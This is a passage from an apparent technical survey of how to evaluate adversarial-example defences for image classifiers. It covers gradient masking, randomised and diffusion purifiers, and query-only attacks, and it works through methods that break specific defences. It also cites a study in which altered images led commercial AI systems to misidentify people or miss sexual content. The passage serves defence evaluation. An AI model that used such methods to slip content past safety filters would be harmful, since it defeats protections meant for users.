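| SE-SNN | Random | 13.9% → 12.5% | 15.9% → 5.9% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | Random | 58.6% → 37.6% | 39.0% → 10.8% |
| Anti-Adversaries | Deterministic | 43.6% → 25.9% | 43.6% → 21.2% |
| k-WTA | Deterministic | 48.2% → 30.7% | 37.5% → 15.3% |

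Smoothing lowered accuracy in every case, by 0.7 to 28.2 percentage points. Against the random defences, it worked best combined with EOT. Against parametric noise injection, ten-step PGD left 50.6% accuracy by itself, 49.1% with EOT, 48.7% with smoothing and 34.8% with both. However, the combination computes 256 gradients per step, while each method alone computes 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues still found the combination better when they gave each separate method 32 samples, but that is far fewer than 256, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

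The theorem behind the attack doesn't cover k-WTA, because it assumes a Lipschitz network and a k-WTA network has jumps. It also limits the error in the value of the smoothed loss when the attacker estimates it from a finite number of samples, whereas the attack averages gradients, which leave out the jumps. On the 0-1 loss networks by Xue and colleagues, an attacker would have to average values of the loss instead.

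The 30.7% for k-WTA is also far above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with 20,000 points per step. The two groups may have attacked different networks, but the gap suggests that even an attack designed for rough losses can make a discontinuous defence look much stronger than it is.

### The cost of an attack

An attack that defenders dismiss as taking too much computation may still be feasible. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted the attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The PixelDefend paper had also ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because of the computation required.

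Athalye and colleagues reject the argument in general. They say that if two defences fail on the same images, but one takes one second to attack and the other takes ten, the slower one to attack is no more robust. They are right about robust accuracy, which depends on whether an adversarial example exists in the ball, not on how long it takes to find.

The amount of computation an attack needs can still matter in practice. The averaging attack on k-WTA evaluates the network about two million times per image, 50,000 times as often as 40-step PGD. An attacker who must alter thousands of images an hour might give up. But an attacker with a copy of the network can do the work in advance, and for many purposes needs only one successful image. A designer who relies on attacks needing a lot of computation should therefore claim a specific amount, such as a number of evaluations per image, and show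 that no attack needs less. None of the designers discussed here did this, and an attack on k-WTA that needs less computation may well exist.

### Expert attacks and automated evaluation

A related reply is that each attack needs an expert to design it, while most real attackers are not experts. Tramèr and colleagues partly agree, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But they used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. They also published the code, so anyone can now repeat the attacks without knowing how to design them.

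Attackers who can't see a model's weights, and so can't compute its gradient, don't always need a new method. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public image models and showed the altered images to commercial AI systems whose weights they couldn't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify people or miss sexual content, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The experiment doesn't test any of the defences above.

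The need for experts is a greater problem for evaluation, since a defence may look robust only because no expert has had time to attack it. AutoAttack was an early attempt to automate such attacks, and its query attack exposed much of the weakness of k-WTA. However, AutoAttack still left 18.50% accuracy on one of Xiao and colleagues' networks, while the averaging attack left at most 0.16% on the two that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Work on automated robustness testing has continued, for example with *Auto-ART* in 2026.

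*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it directly that take less computation than strong attacks. One measure is the average size of the gradient, on the theory that masked networks have a steep, uneven loss near the data. Another is the angle between the gradient and the direction of the worst perturbation that PGD finds. Gomes reports that some of these measures capture the extent of masking in different networks.

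Gomes compared several attacks at a radius of 8/255 to decide which networks were masked. The SPSA attack estimates the slope of the loss from its values.

| Network | One-step attack | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| One-step adversarial training, radius 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
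| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

PGD alone exposes the second network. On the last two networks, which are published defences, PGD and SPSA agree within half a point, but both are badly wrong. A designer who compared only these two attacks would have found no sign of gradient masking.

Measures that need little computation can also mislead. The threshold network in the previous section has a gradient of size zero, which the first measure would count as a sign of a smooth loss, and the angle in the second measure is undefined. An evaluator can use such measures to decide which networks to examine more closely, but a good score can't replace an attack designed for the defence.

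### Broken networks and surviving principles

Finally, a defender can argue that breaking one network doesn't refute the principle behind it. Tramèr and colleagues accept this, and say other versions of the techniques they broke may well improve robustness. The reverse can also happen, as with Defense-GAN, where the attack that defeats the principle fails on the actual system.

How much it helps to modify a defence after an attack depends on what the attack exploited. A designer could repair the numerical fault that made gradients explode in stochastic activation pruning. The averaging attack on k-WTA, however, needs only a loss that tends to rise in some direction over a distance comparable to the size of the perturbation ball, however jagged the loss is at smaller scales. Making the jumps larger or more frequent doesn't necessarily remove that trend, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that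 the fluctuations may even create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be right.

A discontinuous network can still lack such a trend. The threshold network does, at least for an attacker who only samples nearby points, but it still has an adversarial example. For the principle to hold, a designer would have to build a network whose jumps prevent wrong answers inside the ball, rather than just making them harder to find.

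## Attacks on randomised defences

The theory of mixtures shows that hiding a defence's random draws from the attacker can protect some images that no single member of the mixture would protect. But random draws also make gradients noisy, which protects an image only until an attacker averages the noise away. Results from ordinary attacks combine both effects, so researchers have had to work out how much robustness remains after careful averaging.

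### The number of draws

With EOT, the random error in the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the noise in the gradient is normally distributed and the true average gradient at each pixel is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

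| Draws per step | Pixels moved in the right direction | Share of the best possible progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 20 | 67% | 35% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

Many published tests use 20 draws. With that number, the attack in this example would move a third of the pixels the wrong way. Taking more steps also helps, because each step uses fresh draws. A test with too few draws and steps overstates robustness, even if every sampled gradient is exact.

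### Ensemble everything everywhere

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that claimed high robustness without adversarial training. It gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Small additional classifiers make predictions from several layers of the network, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

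1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the layer's top class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

An invented example shows how this rule can mislead a gradient attack. Suppose five layers all favour the right class, "cat", and after step 1 their scores for "dog" are −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. Step 2 raises each score by 1, so CrossMax outputs −2 for "dog". If the attacker raises the first layer's score from −1 to −0.5, the output falls to −2.5. An attacker who follows the gradient will therefore lower the "dog" score in the layer that is closest to a wrong answer. If the defence took a plain mean instead, raising the "dog" score in any layer would help the attacker. This masking occurs even though CrossMax is a continuous function of the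 scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at a radius of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with up to 100 draws, up to 400 steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
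| Best of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Long PGD runs did better than AutoAttack even without EOT, probably because many steps average out some of the noise. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack and then testing the altered images on the real defence, so EOT alone would have left much of the masking in place. In a separate test on 32 images, using more than 100 draws did not consistently improve the results.

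Plots of the loss around an image also pointed to two causes. The surface had large spikes, which disappeared when the attackers fixed the random draws, but a significant local minimum remained.

The attackers also tested the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness. This check can expose a weak attack before anyone has found a stronger one.

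Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that the network's gradients look meaningful. If an attacker starts from a blank image and changes it without limit to raise the network's score for "cat", the resulting image has cat-like features. Many robust networks have this property, but the new results show that a network can have it and still be easy to fool.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation had overstated the attack's success. Its code ran several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the corrected report withdrew the affected results. For the new PGD attack, the team saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program. Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy only if the altered images lie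 within the perturbation ball.

### When the average loss points the wrong way

EOT can fail against a random ensemble even if the attacker computes the average gradient exactly. Suppose the defence picks one of two classifiers with equal probability. Both classify a single pixel value p, which starts at 120 and which the attacker can change by up to 8. The true class's lead is 0.02 × (124.5 − p) in the first classifier and 0.15 × (p − 111) in the second.

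| Pixel value | Lead in the first classifier | Lead in the second classifier | Robustness of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Always right |
| 120 | 0.09 | 1.35 | Always right |
| 128 | −0.07 | 2.55 | Right half the time |

Brightening the pixel would fool the first classifier, but the second classifier's cross-entropy is steeper, so following the gradient of the average loss darkens it. PGD ends at a pixel value of 112 wherever in the ball it starts, and the mixture appears perfectly robust, although its robust accuracy on this image is 1/2. PGD misses the error because the average loss and the average number of errors peak at different pixel values.

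An attacker can attack each member of a random ensemble separately and keep the change that fools the largest share of them. This search gets harder with many members, because a change that fools one may not fool the others. A test that relies on the average gradient can miss changes that fool a large share of the members, which is consistent with Dbouk and Shanbhag's report that random ensembles are more vulnerable than first claimed.

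### Diffusion purification

A purification defence tries to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The most prominent recent ones use diffusion models, which are networks trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing it a little at a time. Purification has three stages:

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise z to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where a smaller a means more noise.
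2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each.
3. Classify the result.

The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking image. An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory because standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each step. The gradient also differs on each run because the noise is new.

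Early evaluators saved memory by approximating the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) use checkpointing to compute it exactly in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They store only the image and the noise at each step, then recompute everything else during the backward pass. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the computation takes about twice as long.

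The MEFA attacks targeted DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, and an energy-based purifier, which repeatedly adjusts an image to look more natural while adding noise. The attacks used 20 draws per step. The CIFAR-10 tests used 510 images at a radius of 8/255, and the ImageNet tests used 100 images at 4/255.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy with approximate gradients | Accuracy with exact gradients |
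|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure with a wide ResNet | ImageNet | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier, smooth version | CIFAR-10 | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The earlier DiffPure figures come from its designers, who used different samples of images. Lee and Kim had also already found most of the drop on CIFAR-10 in 2023, when they estimated DiffPure's accuracy at 46.84%, so exact gradients lowered the best estimate by only about four points.

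For the energy-based purifier, the earlier figure comes from BPDA with the identity function, which approximates 1,500 purification steps poorly. Du and colleagues had to retrain this purifier with a smooth activation function, and they leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work. The 6.08% figure therefore doesn't strictly apply to the original purifier, but the two versions had similar accuracies under BPDA, 53.5% for the original and 49.8% for the smooth one.

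Exact gradients still require a lot of computation. With 100 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 1,500 purification steps per draw, the attacker has to compute and differentiate three million purification steps per image. Du and colleagues say that attacks with 100 steps can take several days even without the parallel draws.

### Random results at test time

The final test is random too, because the defence draws new noise when it classifies the finished adversarial example. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. Averaging the predictions over 50 purifications gave 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

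Averaging reduces the variance, but it also changes the defence. If a purifier leads to the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 50 purifications is right about 90% of the time. If it does so only 40% of the time, the vote is nearly always wrong. On the 510 images, averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy without an attack from 89.0% to 93.3% and lowered its accuracy under attack from 45.7% to 42.8%. Researchers therefore need to state whether an accuracy figure is for one prediction or an average.

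Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. This can happen when an evaluator tests the image after every attack step and counts the first wrong answer as a success. If noise alone causes an error 3% of the time, 100 independent tests have about a 95% chance of producing at least one error, even if the attack has no effect.

DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, was reported to reduce its accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and retested the finished images with 50 purifications each, they measured 61.57%. They conclude that how evaluators handle randomness can change the result substantially. However, an attacker who can submit many images still benefits from successes that depend on a lucky random draw.

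### Compression and known draws

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separate the effect of randomness from that of purification. They use the same fixed random draws for the attack and the test, so the attacker knows exactly how the purifier will behave. Their ImageNet attacks used BPDA instead of PGD.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | ImageNet, radius 4/255 |
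|---|---|---|
| One gradient per step, draws unknown | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT, draws unknown | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Draws known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

They attribute the remaining 23.7% to compression. With the random draws fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly altered images from an average ℓ2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24, so the classifier's inputs differed much less from one another. Purifiers that compressed more were also more robust. When the attacker knew the draws, a purifier that shrank perturbations to 55% of their size kept only 0.1% accuracy, while one that shrank them to 25% kept 18.5%.

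Purification moves adversarial images further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back. The purifier's own noise moves an image much further than the attacker does. In one test, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it.

This noise also limits EOT. Perturbations optimised for different sets of draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, which EOT raised to 0.17. Liu and Wei therefore compare EOT to a transfer attack, since the perturbation is optimised against an average system and is then used against one particular version of it.

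They describe the whole difference between known and unknown draws as gradient masking, but this goes too far. For any defence,

max over x′ of P(error at x′) ≤ E[ max over x′ of the error for the given draws ].

On the left, one altered image has to work against all the draws, while on the right the attacker can choose a different image for each set of draws. In the earlier coin example, where each classifier failed at a different pixel value, an attacker always succeeds if they know how the coin landed and succeeds half the time if they don't, even though no gradient is masked.

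The 23.7% is therefore the relevant estimate of robust accuracy if the random draws leak or the attacker can predict them. If the draws stay secret, the true robust accuracy may be higher, with 59.3% as an upper estimate. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% on a similar purifier, which suggests that a better attack would lower the 59.3% considerably.

### Why the checklist misses noise

Many researchers have taken it as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradients if it shows none of Athalye and colleagues' five signs of masking. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that did so, including those on Learn2Perturb and weight-covariance alignment. These are two of the noisy networks that Eustratiadis and colleagues later weakened by smoothing the loss.

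Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds Gaussian noise of learned strength inside the network. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at a radius of 4/255, with 25 draws for EOT.

| Network | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | Ten-step PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
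| ResNet-50 without noise | 61.7% | 50.9% | Not needed |
| ResNet-50 with noise in the weights | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD by almost ten points, but with EOT the noisy network was six points less accurate than the ordinary one. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with a transformer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the noise appeared to add four points but actually lowered accuracy by one.

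The checklist compares attacks with each other, so it works best when gradients are useless or badly wrong, whereas noise only makes them less accurate. A multi-step attack still beats a one-step attack because it can correct its direction as it goes. A larger perturbation ball still leads to more successes, and an attack without any limit can fool the model on every image. All the comparisons therefore come out as they should, even though every attack is weaker than it could be. Query attacks don't provide an independent check, because noise in the model's outputs disrupts them as well.

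Popovic and colleagues recommend adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to the checklist, but warn that even EOT may not reveal every case of gradient masking. For example, CrossMax's gradients were still masked after averaging.

### Recent claims of high robustness

Randomised purifiers rank differently under AutoAttack than under a long PGD attack with EOT. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for both attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

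| Defence | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues | 61.72% | 64.68% |
| DiffPure | 71.03% | 46.84% |
| Purifier by Lee and Kim | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| MimicDiffusion | 75.45% | 68.20% |
| Purifier by Dai and colleagues | 82.02% | 80.86% |

Of the two attacks, AutoAttack was stronger against the adversarially trained network but weaker against every purifier. A purifier's AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence that the purifier beats adversarial training.

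The purifier in the last row blurs the image and then sharpens it with a diffusion model. Its designers call it gradient-free because purifying an image requires no gradients, but an attacker can still use gradients against it. The 80.86% comes from the designers' own incomplete attack, in which the gradient went only through the diffusion model because their code for the blur blocked it. A blur that averages neighbouring pixels is linear, and an attacker could easily rewrite the code to let the gradient through.

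In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) claim a record robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Their purifier adds much more noise than DiffPure and steers the result towards a random point at a set distance from the input. It needs only 29 denoising steps on ImageNet and about one second per image, which makes it practical to compute exact gradients. Their evaluation passed two important checks by using exact gradients and 20 random draws per attack step. They did not test attacks designed for the purifier's noise and steering, which they left to future work.

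The record is less certain. It beats the previous best figure in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, by about two points, but the standard error on the 512 test images is also about two points. Nguyen and colleagues label these ImageNet figures as AutoAttack results, whereas Dai and colleagues list the same 42.15% under PGD with EOT. The difference matters because on CIFAR-10 NADD kept 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT.

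The older purifier is also a weak benchmark. Räber, Aczel and colleagues point out in *Keep It Real* (2025) that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for it. Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation, but they also expect extra noise to help in "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model", which is close to a description of gradient masking.

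Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, use a network of simulated oscillators that start in random states and synchronise with their neighbours. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns the labels. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255, against the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with 20 draws.

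The network passed some of their further checks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.8% with ten steps to 76.1% with 100, and accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack. But PGD examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with no access to the network did better than one with full access, which is one of the five signs of masking. This also makes the 76.63% estimate of robust accuracy about six points too high. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

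The result also depends heavily on how many dimensions each oscillator has. Increasing the number from two to four raised accuracy on unaltered images from 86.8% to 92.1%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The researchers suggest that the extra dimensions let a perturbation avoid the pull of neighbouring oscillators, but they have no theory that predicts which settings are robust.

### Repeated attempts

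If an altered image fools the defence with probability q and every try uses fresh, independent draws, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. One that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance in ten tries and a 92% chance in 50.

Defences with the same expected accuracy can therefore differ greatly in security. Suppose two defences both keep 80% accuracy under the best attack. Defence A is always right on 80% of the images and always wrong on the rest, while defence B is right 80% of the time on every image.

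| Tries per image | Images that fool defence A at least once | Images that fool defence B at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |

To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to classify each adversarial example many times and report how often it succeeds. The right threshold depends on the application. Athalye and colleagues required ten successes out of ten against random resizing, but an attacker who can retry needs only one if a single error unlocks a phone or lets a banned image through a filter.

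The attacker may not need to alter the image. If the defence's noise alone causes an error on 1% of tries, 100 submissions of the original image have a 63% chance of producing at least one error.

A defender can limit the number of attempts if the system can recognise that they come from the same person. Another option is to compute the random draws from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But an attacker can change one pixel by one brightness level and get new draws. Averaging many predictions removes most of the benefit of retrying, but it requires running the defence many times for every image. The defence then behaves almost like a deterministic classifier, and its robustness can no longer come from keeping the draws secret.

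## Attackers who can only query the model

A company that runs an image classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret. Attackers can then send images and read the answers, but they can't compute gradients or replace part of the network with a smooth approximation. Each query may cost money, and the company may block an account that looks suspicious. Hiding the gradient helps most in this setting. An attacker limited to queries would almost certainly never find the adversarial perturbation in the earlier threshold example.

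The outputs of ordinary networks give an attacker much more information. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.05. The attack always succeeded, after 115 queries on average. Square Attack uses the network's scores. Attacks that see only the predicted label typically need thousands of queries. Several defences therefore leave the network unchanged and alter the scores it returns.

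### Measuring a slope from outputs

A score-based attack usually tracks the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Some attacks estimate its slope from finite differences:

g_i = [ L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h,

where L is the margin or a similar loss, e_i changes only pixel value i, and h is a small step. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a whole CIFAR-10 image, so attackers measure only some of the values at each step or use random directions that change all of them at once. Square Attack estimates no slope and only checks whether a change lowers the margin.

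*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to the returned probabilities to disrupt finite-difference estimates. In the two-pixel classifier, the true class's lead is 0.68 when pixel a is 121 and 0.52 when it is 119, so the estimated slope is 0.16/2 = 0.08. If the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each lead, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the wrong sign 29% of the time. Reducing h from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the difference between the leads but not the noise, so the estimate's standard deviation rises to 1.4.

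On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a variance of 0.0001 cut the success rate of one finite-difference attack from 100% to 73%, and a variance of 0.01 cut it to 2%. But the noise can change the predicted label. If two classes' probabilities differ by δ and each gets noise of standard deviation σ, the noise reverses their order with probability Φ(−δ/(√2·σ)). For a gap of 0.1, this probability is about one in a trillion at a variance of 0.0001 and 24% at a variance of 0.01.

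### The price of averaging

As with EOT, averaging the answers to k identical queries divides the noise by √k. In the two-pixel example, with h = 1:

| Queries per image (k) | Noise in the estimated slope | Wrong sign | Queries per slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 29% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 13% | 8 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.2% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | Almost never | 200 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries the attacker needs, but it doesn't move the adversarial example or improve the network's robust accuracy. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand queries, an attack that takes 115 queries costs about 12 cents, and repeating each query 25 times raises this to about $2.90.

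Khan and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 samples did not make a finite-difference attack that measures one pixel value at a time effective. One reason they give is that the attack's loss contains a logarithm, and the average logarithm of a noisy probability differs from the logarithm of the true one. An attacker can remove most of this error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and a larger h would also help. Their adaptive attacks only averaged the noise and doubled the number of steps, so the result doesn't show that output noise protects against averaging in general.

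### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random factor m, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. A positive factor preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label can't change. The ratio between any two probabilities changes to

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m.

Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.60, and the attacker finds a change that lowers it to 0.55. The actual margin falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the service happens to use m = 0.5 for the old image and m = 10 for the new one, the returned margins are 0.10 and 0.76, so the attacker rejects a useful change.

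To test the defence against averaging, Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on ResNet-18 with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps, averaging k queries at each step. They repeated the test with larger k on 1,000 images. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
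| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Noise in the image | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Noise in the logits | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Noise inside the network | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

With ten queries per step, the attack succeeded 43% to 55% of the time against random scaling, compared with 70% to 83% against the earlier noise defences. With 100 queries per step, the gap shrank to about ten percentage points. The attack's success rate against image noise fell when the number of queries per step rose from 25 to 100, probably because the query limit left fewer steps.

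Averaging still helps the attacker here, even though it doesn't recover the true probabilities. In the two-class example with m between 0.5 and 10, the average returned margin falls with the true margin, from 0.70 for the old image to 0.46 for the new one. The difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 0.33, and averaging ten queries per image reduces this to 0.10.

An attacker may not need to average, because multiplying every logit by m doesn't change the ratio of the gaps between them. Suppose the three highest logits are 3, 2 and 0. The gap between the first and second, divided by the gap between the first and third, is 1/3. If m = 5, the logits become 15, 10 and 0, and the ratio is still 1/3. AutoAttack's "difference of logits ratio" loss uses the same cancellation. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker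 could compute this ratio exactly from one query. Differences between the logarithms of the probabilities give the same ratio, unless m is so large that the computer rounds some probabilities to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but not this loss, so the attack success rates they report may be far too low.

### Misleading scores without randomness

A deterministic defence returns the same altered scores each time, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes an early example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which changes the logits to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction. In one version, the returned margin rises and falls like a sine wave as the true margin falls, so an attack that accepts only changes that lower this returned margin gets stuck in a trough.

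Two groups broke this version in 2026 with nearly the same method. When the attack stalls, it switches to seeking higher values until it stalls again, then switches back. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, argue that any smooth stretch of the curve gives the attacker a reliable direction, so their curve jumps. For a true margin L, the defence works as follows:

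1. Divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ, and let B be the start of the interval that contains L.
2. Check whether L lies in one of many narrow stripes, which together cover about half of each interval.
3. If it does, return B + hτ + (1 − h)(L − B), which falls as L falls.
4. If it doesn't, return B + hτ − h(L − B), which rises as L falls.

The defence adjusts the top class's score to produce this margin and leaves the other scores alone, so the label stays the same. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, as in Fu and colleagues' tests, the returned margins include these:

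| True margin | In a stripe | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | Yes | 3.90 |
| 2.90 | Yes | 3.83 |
| 2.80 | No | 0.96 |
| 2.70 | Yes | 3.69 |
| 2.60 | No | 1.02 |

An attacker who reaches a true margin of 2.80 sees 0.96, and every smaller margin in the same interval then looks worse.

Fu and colleagues analyse a version that chooses between the two formulas at random, using the first with probability p. They prove that an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ−ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries, if the margin starts at τ or more and each step changes it by less than ε. For p = 1/2, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.05%. In their experiments, however, ordinary Square Attack fooled a WideResNet with this defence on 30% of images, so the assumptions often fail in practice.

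They recommend the deterministic version, because repeated queries defeat the random version. An attacker who sees two different answers for one image knows that the higher answer comes from the first formula and can minimise it. At p = 1/2, seeing both answers takes three queries on average, not the five that Fu and colleagues calculate.

The next table gives the accuracy of the WideResNet on 1,000 ImageNet images under four versions of Square Attack, with a radius of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries.

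| Rule for accepting changes | No defence | AAA, sine version | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only improvements | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Some worse changes, at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Some worse changes, at a falling rate | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The attack that produced the 60.9% was weak, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. Fu and colleagues nonetheless treat the 60.9% as the defence's worst case.

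A better attack uses the two formulas to recover the true margin L from one query, without knowing where the stripes are. Within each interval, the second formula returns only values up to B + hτ, and the first returns only higher ones. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore identify the formula and solve for L. For example, a returned margin of 0.96 is below 1.8, so L = (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.80, while 3.69 is above 1.8, so L = (3.69 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2.70. Keeping τ and h secret may not help for long, because the returned margin has slopes of 1 − h and −h times the true slope, and the ratio of the two gives h.

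### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose a different distortion for each image, based on the network's own gradient. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities. For each query, the defence does the following:

1. Compute the probabilities and the Jacobian J, which records how each logit changes with each pixel.
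2. Compute −JᵀJ∇f, where ∇f is the slope of the gap with respect to the logits. If the returned gap had this slope instead, it would appear to rise in the direction in which the true gap falls.
3. Search for new probabilities whose gap comes as close as possible to this, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5.
4. If a different class now has the highest probability, swap its value with that of the original top class, so that the label stays the same.

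On ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The defence makes each prediction take about 15% longer. When Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries, the defence cut its success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% for random logit scaling and 43.4% for AAA.

However, the false slope rarely points the opposite way from the true one. On ten ImageNet images, the angle between them ranged from 24.5° to 84.4° and was often about 50°. When the angle is below 90°, a small enough step along the false slope still reduces the true gap, and at 50° the reduction is 64% of the best possible. For attacks that try random changes, Javeri and colleagues prove that the chance of misjudging a very small step is at least the angle divided by 180°, or 28% at 50°. An attacker who judges most steps correctly can still make progress, but needs more queries.

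### What can undo a fixed bias

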